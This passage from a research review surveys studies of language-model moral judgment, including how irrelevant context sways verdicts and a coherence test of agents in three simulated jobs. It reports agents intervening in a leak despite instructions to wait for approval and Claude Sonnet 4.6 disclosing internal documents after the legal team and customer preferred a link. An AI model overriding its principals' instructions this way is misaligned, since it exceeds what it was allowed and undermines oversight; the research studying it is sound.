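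The study tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1. On questions with a clearly right answer, adding unpleasant descriptions made Llama about 30 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. Most of that drop probably came from the added text itself rather than its emotional tone, because no model did more than 9 points worse after unpleasant descriptions than after neutral ones. Tone had a much larger effect when Gemma judged other people's behaviour. It was 53 points more likely to give the verdict "wrong" after an unpleasant description than after a neutral one.

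Gemma 3 4B is also the small model that tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the rewritten rubrics. It can evidently mention nearly every consideration that philosophers want, even though the mention of a smell can change its verdicts. Neither telling the models to ignore irrelevant context nor letting Qwen reason first reliably helped. In one case, Qwen used the earlier experience to predict what the user would probably do, although the question was what the user should do.

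These results may not apply to stronger models, since the effects were consistently smaller on GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study. Shaw and colleagues also accept that people can disagree about what is morally irrelevant. Such disagreement affects how to interpret *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), in which added context made most models 5 to 15 points more likely to choose an action that breaks a moral rule. Context about consequences produced the largest shift, which isn't necessarily a fault, since a utilitarian would want a model to respond to consequences.

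### Coherence before content

All these tests need someone to say what good reasoning contains. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argue that researchers should first check whether a model's choices follow any consistent policy. They propose four conditions:

- *Stability.* Rewording a case without changing its morally relevant facts shouldn't change the choice.
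- *Monotonicity.* As one relevant factor increases, such as the harm from a chemical leak, the model may change its choice at some point but shouldn't keep switching back and forth.
- *Decisiveness.* The model shouldn't act half the time and refrain half the time in the same situation.
- *Pareto viability.* If everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the model should choose it.

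Each condition yields a score of at most 1. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a model that scores 0 on any condition scores 0 overall. A program that always acted would get perfect scores on the first three conditions, but it would be right in only half the cases that test the fourth, which counts as 0.

The team tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent monitors a factory and finds a chemical leak, but it has been instructed to wait for approval before intervening. In another, it decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to answer a bank customer's question about data or only link to the privacy policy. Each case had five wordings and five levels of seriousness.

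No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Average scores ran from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GLM 5.1, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 in between. When only the wording changed, the rate at which a model acted shifted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case for eight of the nine models. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the bank.

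Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved sensibly in some cases, recommending the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost almost nothing and 2% when it would take half the customer's pension. In the bank scenario, it always disclosed the information, which earned full marks for decisiveness. But it often still disclosed it after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link instead. Its Pareto score there was 0.43 and its overall score was 0.81. Since 0.81 is the fourth root of 0.43, the other three scores must have been close to 1.

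Libert and colleagues suggest that language-model agents may not yet be the kind of thing that anyone can align with human values. Their three scenarios are too few to support such a broad claim, as they partly acknowledge. They also designed the dilemmas to be evenly balanced, and a small change in wording is most likely to change a decision when the reasons on each side are nearly equal. If two options are equally good, an agent does nothing wrong by choosing between them at random, although its owner may still want to know in advance what it will do.

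The stability results are harder to excuse, because a hospital that approved an agent after testing one version of its instructions could get nearly the opposite behaviour after someone reworded them. The test also requires less moral agreement than a rubric, because people who disagree about whether the agent should stop the leak can still agree that its decision shouldn't depend on punctuation. They would still have to agree on which facts are relevant, and a model could pass by being consistently callous. Libert and colleagues therefore describe coherence as a minimum requirement for alignment, not a target. They also warn against using the score as a reward in training, because a model might learn to follow rigid rules instead of responding to the details of each case.
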